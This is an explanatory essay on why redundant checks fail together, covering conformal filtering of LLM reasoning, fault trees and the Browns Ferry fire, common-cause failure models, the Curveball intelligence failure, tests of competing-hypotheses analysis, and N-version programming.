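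Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, illustrate the rule with this proof, where "p² is even" may stay only if "p² = 2q²" stays. Suppose a system gives step 2 a risk score of 0.6, gives the other steps at most 0.3, and removes anything above 0.5. Filtering claim by claim deletes only step 2, which leaves a proof with a missing step. The ancestor rule also deletes steps 3 to 7, so only the opening assumption remains. This needlessly removes most of the proof if step 2 was right, as it is here, but the reader never sees a conclusion without the steps that support it.

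### Setting the cut-off

The 0.5 in that example was arbitrary. Rubin-Toles and colleagues get their risk scores by asking GPT-4 for five more answers to the same question. The fewer of those answers contain a claim, the riskier it is. These scores guarantee nothing, since a model can repeat the same mistake five times. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such scores into a cut-off with a known error rate, using past answers that people have labelled:

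1. For each labelled answer, raise the cut-off from the bottom. At each level, drop the claims above it, and then drop any claim that has lost an ancestor.
2. Record the level at which the remaining claims first fail to be coherently factual.
3. Sort the n recorded levels from lowest to highest and find the one at position α(n + 1), rounded down, where α is the error rate that the user will accept.
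4. For a new answer, use the highest available cut-off below that level.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 10%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest failure level. The new answer also has a failure level, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones and there are no ties, that level is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. In the other 90% of cases it lies above the cut-off, and everything the filter keeps is coherently factual.

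The guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't mean that any particular answer is 90% likely to be right. Deleting everything would also meet it, because an empty answer contains no errors, so the important measure is how much of the answer is kept.

On GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Claim-by-claim filtering missed its targets under this stricter standard. The researchers also filtered solutions at α = 5% and asked the model to complete what was left. Its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the method, but only to 26% with claim-by-claim filtering.

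Stricter targets remove far more claims, partly because the risk score rates unusual methods as riskier. Hittesdorf and colleagues describe a correct 12-step solution that used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely used these formulas when it answered again, so the original method kept none of the 12 steps. Their own score, a learned combination of up to 30 features, including a claim's position in the graph, kept nine. At a 97% target, it raised the average number of claims kept per problem from 0.73 to 1.76, but the solutions averaged 7.3 claims, so most of the reasoning was still lost.

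Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the cut-off while the model is still writing. The model stops when the estimated risk of its steps so far gets too high, and can rethink from there. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model corrected 43% of its wrong answers this way and spoiled 16% of its right ones. Filtering the finished output instead corrected 12% and spoiled 70%.

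### Who draws the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the graphs, and it can make mistakes. An extra arrow makes the filter delete good claims, while a missing one lets a claim stay after the claims supporting it have been removed.

The guarantee holds even with a bad graph if people label the past answers by reading each filtered answer and judging its coherence directly, though the filter then keeps fewer claims than it would with a good graph. Labelling single claims and trusting the graph for the rest takes less work, but a missing arrow can then leave an error uncounted in the calibration too. These single-claim labels worked on the competition problems, where the researchers could compare them with direct judgements. On a set of word problems, where they had only single-claim labels, the error rates were somewhat off target, and the researchers name incorrect graphs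 as one possible reason.

GPT-4o also struggled with long answers. For biographies it drew nonsensical graphs with loops, which is not surprising, since most facts about a life don't follow from one another. Hittesdorf and colleagues had two people verify the links in their 202 mathematics solutions, so those results are weak evidence of how well the method works with unchecked graphs.

Even a perfect graph contains only the claims someone wrote down. A graph of the hospital's five subclaims about its dose calculator would have left out the kilogram assumption.

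## Finding shared causes with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from a failure instead of the claims. An engineer names one failure that must not happen, asks what could directly cause it, and asks the same about each cause until the causes are simple enough to check. An assumption that nobody listed as a subclaim, such as the hospital's use of kilograms, is more likely to come up this way because someone has to ask how a dangerous dose could get through.

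The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the fault tree method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff had been taking a course in it since 1975.

### Drawing the tree

The failure at the top of the tree is the *top event*. It should specify what goes wrong and when, as in "the car does not start when the driver turns the key". If the top event is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analysis leaves out too much of the system.

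The immediate causes of the top event are drawn below it and joined by one of two gates. Under an *OR gate*, any one of the causes is enough. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test in progress. Under an *AND gate*, all the causes have to occur. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. They also say that each entry under an OR gate should be a more specific version of the event above it. If an entry causes that event only in combination with something else, the tree is missing an AND gate.

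The analyst repeats this until reaching *basic events*, which are causes that need no further breakdown. The stopping point depends on the purpose. To calculate a probability, the analyst should stop at events for which data exist.

A fault tree tracks failures instead of claims, which swaps the AND and OR gates. The hospital needs all five subclaims to be true, so any one failure is enough, and the failures go under an OR gate. When two reviewers back each other up, the check fails only if both do, so their failures go under an AND gate. Shared errors do the most damage to backups, so the AND gates are the place to look for them.

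### Cut sets

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not cause it if any one of them were removed.

For a small tree, the cut sets take a few lines of algebra. Write + for OR and · for AND. In one of Vesely and colleagues' examples, the top event T needs two faults at once. The first occurs if A, B or C occurs. The second occurs if C occurs, or if A and B both do:

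T = (A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

Multiplying out gives A·C + A·B + B·C + A·B + C + A·B·C, after reducing repeats such as C·C to C. Since C is enough by itself, every longer term containing C is redundant, and so is the second A·B. This leaves:

T = C + A·B

A water supply with two pumps and one shared valve stops if the valve closes (C) or if both pumps fail (A and B), so its cut sets are {C} and {A, B}.

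C was under both branches of the original tree, so it could cause the failure alone, even though the AND gate at the top seemed to require at least two events. If the basic events are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance, a cut set of two events has a one in a million chance, so a cut set containing only C is a thousand times as likely as a pair.

The algebra finds a shared event only if it has the same name everywhere it appears. If one analyst writes "weight in wrong unit" and another writes "clinic not metric", the algebra treats them as separate events. Vesely and colleagues therefore want analysts whose work will be joined to use the same fault definitions.

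Some shared causes don't appear in the tree. To find them, an analyst labels each basic event with things that might link it to others, such as manufacturer, location, power source or maintenance. A computer then picks out the cut sets in which every event has the same label in some category. For example, a flood completes a cut set of two pump failures only if it reaches both pumps. Someone still has to use past failures and judgement to decide which matches are serious, and Vesely and colleagues call this the hardest and slowest part.

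This is a search for what engineers call *common-cause failures*, which are failures that share a cause. In a *common-mode failure*, several parts fail in the same way. The terms have different meanings, although people often use them interchangeably. A single fire can cause two modes of failure by jamming a valve open and cutting the power to a pump. Two pumps can fail in the same mode, by not starting, for unrelated reasons. If two reviewers approve the same bad calculator, they have failed in the same mode, and the hospital needs to know why each of them missed the flaw before it can tell whether a third reviewer would help.

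### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, were sealing a hole in the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room. Cables from the control room above fanned out through the spreading room to the rest of the plant. A design change had called for extra cables, and the workers had broken the original seal to pull them through.

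According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), workers put a temporary seal in a hole in the cable room wall and held a candle to it to check for air leaks. The seal was highly combustible and caught fire. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room, so the draught drew the fire through the hole. The workers fought the fire where it had started and apparently didn't realise that it was spreading on the far side of the wall. In the cable room it spread only a few feet from the hole. By the time anyone noticed the fire on the other side, it had badly damaged cables that controlled Units 1 and 2.

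The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* recounts that the fire lasted nearly six and a half hours and burned the insulation off cables, so the bare wires shorted. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the cables belonged to both safety systems and their backups. The plant lost all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

The operators shut Unit 1 down by hand and lowered the pressure by opening relief valves remotely. They then cooled the reactor with water from a condensate booster pump and the control rod drive pumps, which normally serve other purposes. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the direct loss at about $10 million and the indirect loss at $300–500 million in 1976 dollars, much of it from buying replacement power during an 18-month recovery.

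On a fault tree, "Unit 1 loses all emergency core cooling" sits above an AND gate with one branch for each system. The fire belongs under every branch, so it is a cut set by itself, and adding another system with cables through the same place would not have changed that. An analyst who labelled only the pumps by location could have missed that the cables ran close together. The NRC later required plants to keep redundant safety cables and equipment at least 20 feet apart or protect them in other ways, such as with fire barriers.

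### Drawing a cause or allowing for it

If the analyst can name a shared cause and say what it would disable, it should be an event in the fault tree, placed under every branch it affects. For example, a power supply that feeds two pumps should appear under the failure of each pump. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, take the same view of a digital control system whose failure would disable several other systems.

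For what remains, engineers use a statistical allowance. Two pumps of the same make, serviced by the same crew, will sometimes fail together for reasons that nobody could list in advance. The simplest allowance is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, β, strikes all the parts at once. If each of m parts fails with probability q, then approximately:

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)^m

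If three barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. That cause makes them fail together 1% of the time, and separate failures that happen to coincide add 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

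A fourth barrier of the same kind would barely help. It would reduce the independent figure to 0.01%, but with shared failures included, the total would fall only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the shared portion from 10% to 5% would lower the total for three barriers to about 0.6%.

When errors are rare, beta is close to the correlation r between checkers. For two checkers who each miss 10% of flaws, a beta of 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

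Real equipment can have a beta below 10%. Using US reactor data for 2006–2020, Ma and colleagues estimate that in groups of two motor-driven pumps, about 1.07% of failure-to-start events involve both pumps. Out of 1,000 such events, about 11 involve both pumps and 989 involve one. Each pump fails in about 505 events, 11 of them shared, so beta is about 2%. Ma and colleagues now prefer estimates that start from data on the same type of component, and for pumps these are mostly even lower.

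Even a beta of 2% matters a lot when the parts are reliable. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts, a representative figure in the *Fault Tree Handbook*. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail once in a million attempts. With a beta of 2%, both fail about 21 times in a million.

The share of start failures that involved both pumps also varied by cause. It was 3.47% for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme heat, 1.94% for human error, and 1.52% for design and manufacturing errors.

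With three or more parts, the beta factor model's assumption that a shared failure disables every part is often wrong. Models with several parameters separately estimate the share of failure events that disable one part, two parts, and so on. Ma and colleagues use one of these, the *alpha factor model*, which estimates these shares directly from counts of past events.

Suppose three barriers have 100 recorded failure events, of which 90 hit one barrier, 8 hit two and 2 hit all three. About 20% of any one barrier's failures are shared, but only about 5% involve all three. Setting beta to 20% would overstate the rate of triple failures nearly fourfold. Distinguishing double from triple failures matters even more if two failures are enough to produce a wrong result, as on a panel of three that decides by majority.

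### A tree for the dose calculator

The hospital can use the same method on its approval process. The top event is "a dangerous calculator is approved", and two reviewers both have to approve a calculator before anyone uses it. A first version of the tree has three branches under an AND gate:

- The calculator is dangerous.
- Reviewer 1 misses the flaw.
- Reviewer 2 misses the flaw.

If each reviewer misses the flaw in 10% of dangerous calculators, independently, both miss it in 1%. But both of them compare the calculator with the same specification. Suppose it states that every clinic records weights in kilograms, and that isn't true. The calculator will match the specification perfectly, and neither reviewer will object. The tree needs an OR gate under each reviewer:

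- A dangerous calculator is approved (AND)
  - The calculator is dangerous
  - Reviewer 1 misses the flaw (OR)
    - Reviewer 1 makes a mistake
    - The specification is wrong
  - Reviewer 2 misses the flaw (OR)
    - Reviewer 2 makes a mistake
    - The specification is wrong

"The specification is wrong" now appears under both reviewers in the fault tree. If the specification is wrong for 3% of dangerous calculators, the reviewers approve all of those, plus 1% of the other 97%. The total is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%.

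A third reviewer with the same error rate and the same specification would only bring the total down to 3.1%. Sending someone to look at the scales would reduce it more. If that caught two out of three wrong specifications, the total would fall to about 2% with the original two reviewers.

The 3% is a share of dangerous calculators, but the hospital could easily mistake it for a share of all calculators. The difference is large because a wrong specification can itself make a calculator dangerous. Say that out of 100 calculators, 3 are dangerous because of a wrong specification and 7 because of some unrelated flaw. The reviewers approve all 3 and, on average, 0.07 of the other 7, so they let through about 31% of the 10 dangerous calculators rather than 4%.

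The algebra gives the same warning. Let S be a wrong specification, F any other dangerous flaw, and R₁ and R₂ the reviewers' own mistakes. Then:

T = (F + S) · (R₁ + S) · (R₂ + S) = S + F·R₁·R₂

A dangerous calculator of the ordinary kind needs three things to go wrong before anyone approves it, while a wrong specification needs only itself.

Next comes the search for links that are not yet in the tree. The hospital can label the two reviewers as an engineer would label pumps:

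| Possible link | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Current specification | Current specification |
| Scales on the ward | Kilograms | Kilograms |
| Patients | Surgical | Cardiac |

The first two rows match, and both lead to the pounds clinic. The third row doesn't match, but both wards treat adults, so both reviewers could still miss the rounding error that endangers premature babies. Labelling the wards by patient age would have shown this, so a search for matching labels depends on someone choosing the right ones.

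### Causes that nobody thought of

Vesely and colleagues state that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds credible. In their example, an analyst includes events with a one in a thousand chance and leaves out others with a one in ten thousand chance. Duplicating the equipment reduces the included risks to one in a million, but the omitted risks are still one in ten thousand, so the analyst believes the system is a hundred times safer than it is. They conclude that when a calculation produces a figure such as 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail much more often than that, in some way the analyst did not consider.

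Browns Ferry is only partly an example of this. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) wrote that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. They noted that the plant's construction permit dated from 1966 and its operating licence review from 1970–72. But fire was already a known hazard. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists a 1971 rule on limiting the probability and effect of fires, and a 1974 standard on keeping safety circuits independent. The event "fire where the cables meet" would have been enough for a fault tree, without anyone foreseeing the candle or the draught. It therefore makes sense to include such broad events even when nobody can say how they would start.

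Engineers have several ways to reduce the problem, one of which is a checklist of things that can link failures. The example list in the *Fault Tree Handbook* has 13 categories, including location, flooding, humidity, maintenance and dirt. Analysts can use it to recall whole classes of causes, but it would not have prompted the hospital to question its specification, because it has no entry for design errors. It doesn't name fire either, although "location" and "temperature" might lead an analyst to consider it. Ma and colleagues use cause categories that include fire, design errors and inadequate procedures. Checklists improve as people learn from accidents, so they are weakest for new kinds of system.

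Another approach is to work upwards as well as downwards, taking each part in turn and asking what would happen if it failed. For the hospital, the questions would be what happens if the specification is wrong, the reference book is out of date, or a clinic changes its scales. Vesely and colleagues recommend a team for this, since no one person can survey every fault in a complex system. They also warn that the exercise is useless if the team just fills in forms. Team members with the same background may still leave out the same things.

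Engineers also separate the backups or build them differently, for instance with independently written software. Twenty feet of clear space between the backups helps against any local fire, whatever starts it, but not against a mistake in their shared design.

The statistical allowance covers some causes that nobody anticipated, because the counts behind it include every recorded shared failure, even those with unknown causes. But the usual allowances apply to groups of similar components, so they would not cover a fire that disables quite different systems. They can also be too high, and NRC guidance warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the risk of shared failure.

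Setting the allowance also requires data, which are getting scarcer. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US reactors in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, a period one year shorter, and only two of the 13 were complete failures. The decline is good for the reactors but makes the estimates harder to update. The hospital is worse off because it probably has no record of how often its reviewers make the same mistake. It can still allow a few per cent for shared causes it hasn't found, as long as it treats the figure as a guess and doesn't reduce it just because more reviewers have signed the file.

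## Tracing claims back to their sources and assumptions

When the evidence for a claim consists of reports, the shared cause of their errors is often one person who was the source for several of them. Intelligence analysts constantly face this problem because they rarely see what a report describes and often can't question its source. The US assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is a well-documented failure of this kind.

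In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint summary of their views, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, a search team found no substantial stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Two US inquiries examined the evidence in detail. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman covered Iraq in the chapter *Case Study* (2005). In 2004, a British inquiry examined the UK's intelligence.

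### The source called Curveball

The agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let American officials do the same. It passed the results to the US Department of Defense, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

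According to the Robb-Silberman commission, three other people supplied one report each. One of them took back his story after the war. The Department of Defense warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The estimate nevertheless attributed its claim about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true but hid how much the claim depended on one man.

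The agencies' language also grew firmer as his reports accumulated. In December 2000, they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they couldn't confirm it. By September 2002, the director of central intelligence was telling senators "we know".

Nobody had properly checked Curveball himself. The defence officials who circulated his reports thought validating him was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge only whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and it mostly was. When satellite images showed a wall across a path he said the trucks used, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

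Some CIA officers had doubts. At a meeting in December 2002, one argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. Another senior officer had heard from the foreign service that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the story. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

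### What three reports are worth

The error from miscounting sources is easy to calculate using odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% belief is odds of 0.25. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, so three of them give 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%. If all three repeat one source, only the first counts, and the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%.

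| Where three reports come from | Belief | Belief after one source is discredited |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 94% | 80% |
| Two sources, one of them reported twice | 80% | 50% |
| One source, reported three times | 50% | 20% |

Usually nobody is sure whether the reports share a source, and even a small chance of it matters. Say that a source gives a positive report 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that there is a 10% chance that all three reports come from one person. The probability of seeing three positive reports is then:

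- if the claim is true, 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 54%
- if the claim is false, 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.7%

Together, the three reports multiply the odds by about 20 instead of 64, so the probability that the claim is true comes to 83% instead of 94%. The drop is large because three independent sources would rarely all be wrong in the same way, so if the claim is false, the reports most likely agree because they share a source.

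### Circular reporting

One report can also be mistaken for several. In *circular reporting*, a claim passes from one organisation to another and comes back looking like confirmation. The commission warns that this can happen when intelligence services share reports without saying where they came from. It says Western services seemed so united about Iraq partly because they shared reports and analysis. Even within the US, analysts reading a series of CIA reports often couldn't tell whether a repeated claim came from several people or just one.

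Different types of evidence can also share a source. The British inquiry imagined an informant who reports that a factory has started up, while photographs show trucks moving around it. If the informant based his report only on seeing the trucks, the photographs add almost nothing to it.

### Layering

The inquiries use the term *layering* for building one judgement on another without carrying over the uncertainty of the first. This is the inferential dependence described in the earlier sections, with the added fault that the reader can't see the dependence.

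The Senate committee traces a chain of judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons. Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck, which they took as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From that, they judged that Iraq had restarted production and had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The commission attributes the 500-tonne estimate mainly to gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons, but agrees that the judgment of recent growth depended on the truck movements. A reassessment after the war concluded that those movements had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

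If each of three such steps were 70% likely given the one before, the chain would have a 34% chance of holding. Someone who saw only the last step would put the chance at 70%. If the chain failed, Iraq could still have had a growing stockpile, but the trucks would be no evidence for it.

Analysts also layered judgments about one subject on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The estimate's conclusions about biological and chemical weapons therefore looked separate but both partly depended on Curveball, who had said nothing about chemical weapons.

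The Senate committee doesn't object to building on earlier judgements, which analysts often have to do. It objects to leaving out the accumulated uncertainty.

### Four steps for finding a common origin

The lessons of the Iraq case can be put as a procedure:

1. Trace each item of evidence to its origin.
2. List the assumptions on which the conclusion depends.
3. Remove one source or assumption at a time and see what still stands.
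4. Compare the conclusion with rival explanations.

The checker first writes down who originally saw or measured the thing, how they could have known it, and who passed the information on, then groups items with the same origin. It also helps to note exactly what each item confirms, since Curveball's presence at a site was much easier to confirm than his story about it. When an item is withdrawn, the record should make it possible to notify everyone who used it, which didn't happen with the fabricator's report.

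Counting origins is not enough to settle a question, because some sources are far better than others. The British inquiry pointed out that one photograph of missiles on their launchers outweighs any number of agents' reports that a division has no missiles.

Analysts call the second step a *key assumptions check*. The most important assumption in 2002 was that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The Senate committee found that intelligence collectors had instructions to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether they existed. Officials tended to treat sources who denied that there were weapons as lying or ignorant. If analysts discount every denial, the remaining reports will all support the claim whether or not it is true, even if the sources have never met.

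The third step has to come after the tracing, which shows that Curveball's 100 reports must be deleted together. Deleting any one of them would have changed nothing. In the late 1990s, the agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, and his reports were instrumental in changing "could have" to "has". Without them, the agencies would still have had evidence of Iraq's past production and its failure to account for old stocks. The Senate committee thought this made it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but not to state it as a fact. So the test would probably have reduced the agencies' claim to a suspicion.

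These inquiries had the benefit of hindsight, as the commission acknowledges. But by his own later account, an aide to the CIA's deputy director saw in December 2002 that without Curveball the biological case came down to one other human source and "not much more". The secretary of state still used Curveball's claims at the United Nations two months later, and nobody had told him about the doubts. Testing how much a case depends on one source does little good if the result doesn't reach the person making the decision.

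### Tracing the kilogram assumption

At the hospital where one clinic records weights in pounds, the first step is to ask why each checker of the dose calculator believed that weights were in kilograms. Suppose the programmer, the tester and the analyst all relied on the specification, whose author had copied the unit from the manual for an older system. The two reviewers relied on the scales on their own wards. The pharmacist only confirmed that the reference book gives doses per kilogram, and didn't need to know which units the clinics use.

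Three of the five checks therefore lead back to one line in an old manual. The reviewers add a real observation, but it covers only two wards. Nobody has any information about the outlying clinic.

Next, the hospital lists its assumptions and removes them one by one. Three of them might be:

| Assumption removed | What still stands | What no longer stands |
|---|---|---|
| Every clinic records kilograms | The formula is right, the code follows it, and the tests pass for weights in kilograms | The past records and the reviewers' approval, as evidence about every clinic |
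| The pharmacist read the book correctly | The code follows the formula | The formula, and the tests whose expected doses came from it |
| Patients' kidneys work normally | All five subclaims | The top claim, for patients with failing kidneys |

Given the first row, the hospital can still defend the smaller claim that the calculator gives the right dose for a weight entered in kilograms. It could start using the program on wards where someone has checked the scales. The third row is the gap in the combination rule described earlier, and it is in the table only because someone thought to consider kidney function.

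### Comparing rival explanations

The fourth step has a formal technique, the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). ACH is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few items and lists future events that would change it.

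Ignoring the positive scores is hard to justify, because evidence that strongly favours one hypothesis should count in its favour. The practice borrows from the idea that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it, since a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". But few intelligence questions have an answer that one observation could rule out.

The table can also count the same evidence several times. In this invented example, three reports describe a mobile weapons factory, and a search of the site finds nothing:

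| Evidence | The factory exists | It doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| First report | +1 | −1 |
| Second report | +1 | −1 |
| Third report | +1 | −1 |
| The search finds nothing | −2 | +1 |
| Total of negative scores | −2 | −3 |

The factory hypothesis wins because there is less evidence against it. But if all three reports come from one person, they belong in a single row. The totals then become −2 and −1, and the other hypothesis wins. The scoring doesn't correct for this, and an analyst working row by row can easily overlook it. The final check might not reveal it either, since deleting one of the three reports only produces a tie. An analyst should group the evidence by origin before filling in the table.

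Calculating with odds has the same weakness if the analyst treats every item as independent. The analyst can correct this by using the chain rule from earlier and asking how likely the second report is, given that the first has appeared.

### Tests of the competing-hypotheses method

British and American government handbooks recommend ACH, but few good tests of it exist. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half received a half-day of training in ACH and instructions to use it, while the others received the training only after the experiment.

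All participants had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 of the man's traits (such as the language he spoke), and how common each trait was in each tribe. The right answer was the most likely tribe, which had a 46% chance, while the next most likely had 31%.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
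| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well clues told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how other assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Both groups did only a little better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. ACH got many more analysts to test their assumptions, much like the third step above, but didn't noticeably improve their answers. It also seems to have made them less likely to use the population shares, which they needed here but the method doesn't mention. When the same analysts gave probabilities for each tribe, those who had used ACH were less consistent and slightly less accurate.

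The trial had about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The difference in correct answers was under three percentage points, but the margin of error was about 27 points either way.

Other experiments also found little benefit from ACH. In a randomised trial with 191 law students, those who had learned ACH rated a suspect's guilt much as the others did, and only about a third of them reported using the table. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used clues of varying reliability because earlier tests had treated the evidence as perfectly accurate. They also found no advantage for ACH. An older study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in those with no experience of analysis.

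One defence of ACH is that real intelligence work is nothing like a tidy puzzle with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. That is reasonable for scoring evidence, but the trial couldn't measure whether ACH helps analysts consider more hypotheses, because the exercise supplied all four and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. In 2002, the agencies never seriously considered that Iraq had got rid of its weapons, and a method that made them list that possibility might have helped. The trial also couldn't show whether ACH helps with dependent evidence, because the correct answer assumed that the clues were independent.

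It is also unclear how far the trial tested ACH as Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as ACH requires. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. Dhami and colleagues present their results as a test of how analysts use ACH in practice, which is probably the more useful question for an organisation deciding whether to pay for the training.

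Heuer argued that ACH is especially useful for groups, because the table shows people where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. There is little evidence on this. In a study of nine groups of three students, all using a shared version of ACH, confirmation bias persisted in every group but was stronger where the members started with similar beliefs. The agencies that wrote the Iraq estimate mostly agreed on the main question. They were short of time and skipped the usual outside review, and a senior official later told the Senate committee that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus".

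## Choosing checkers that do not fail together

Checkers can make the same mistake even if they never communicate. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, a method in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Engineers proposed it in the 1970s to make critical software more reliable, but its high cost mostly confined it to systems where lives were at stake. AI has since made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

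### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work and could ask questions only by email. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million.

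Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests. If those two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students had also given similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they found hardest.

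Voting still helped a lot. Single versions failed 700 times per million tests on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

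### Why separate work is not independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. For each case x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible checkers who would get it wrong. This is the difficulty of the case. Two checkers picked at random both get case x wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives:

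P(both wrong) = average of θ² = q² + variance of θ

Here q, the average of θ, is the error rate of a typical checker. Independent errors would give q² alone, so errors are independent only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of the flaws in dose calculators affect adults and 10% affect newborns. Reviewers from adult wards miss 5% of adult flaws and 55% of newborn flaws, or 10% overall. Two of them working separately would both miss 1% of flaws if their misses were independent, but they actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%. This is because a flaw the first reviewer misses more likely than not concerns newborns, and the second reviewer also misses 55% of newborn flaws.

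The variance in this example is 0.0225. Dividing it by q(1 − q) gives the correlation r from earlier, here 0.25. The reviewers' errors follow exactly the same pattern as those of the checkers who copied a leader half the time, although no reviewer copies anyone.

In this model, a bigger panel can also be worse. If more than half of all possible checkers would get a case wrong, adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely. Five of these reviewers, deciding by majority, miss 6.0% of flaws. Nine miss 6.2%, and a very large panel misses 10%, because the majority always outvotes the reviewers who notice a problem with newborns. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which seven versions are better than any other number.

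Dependence can be far stronger when most cases are easy. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of cases cause no program to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.003% if their failures were independent.

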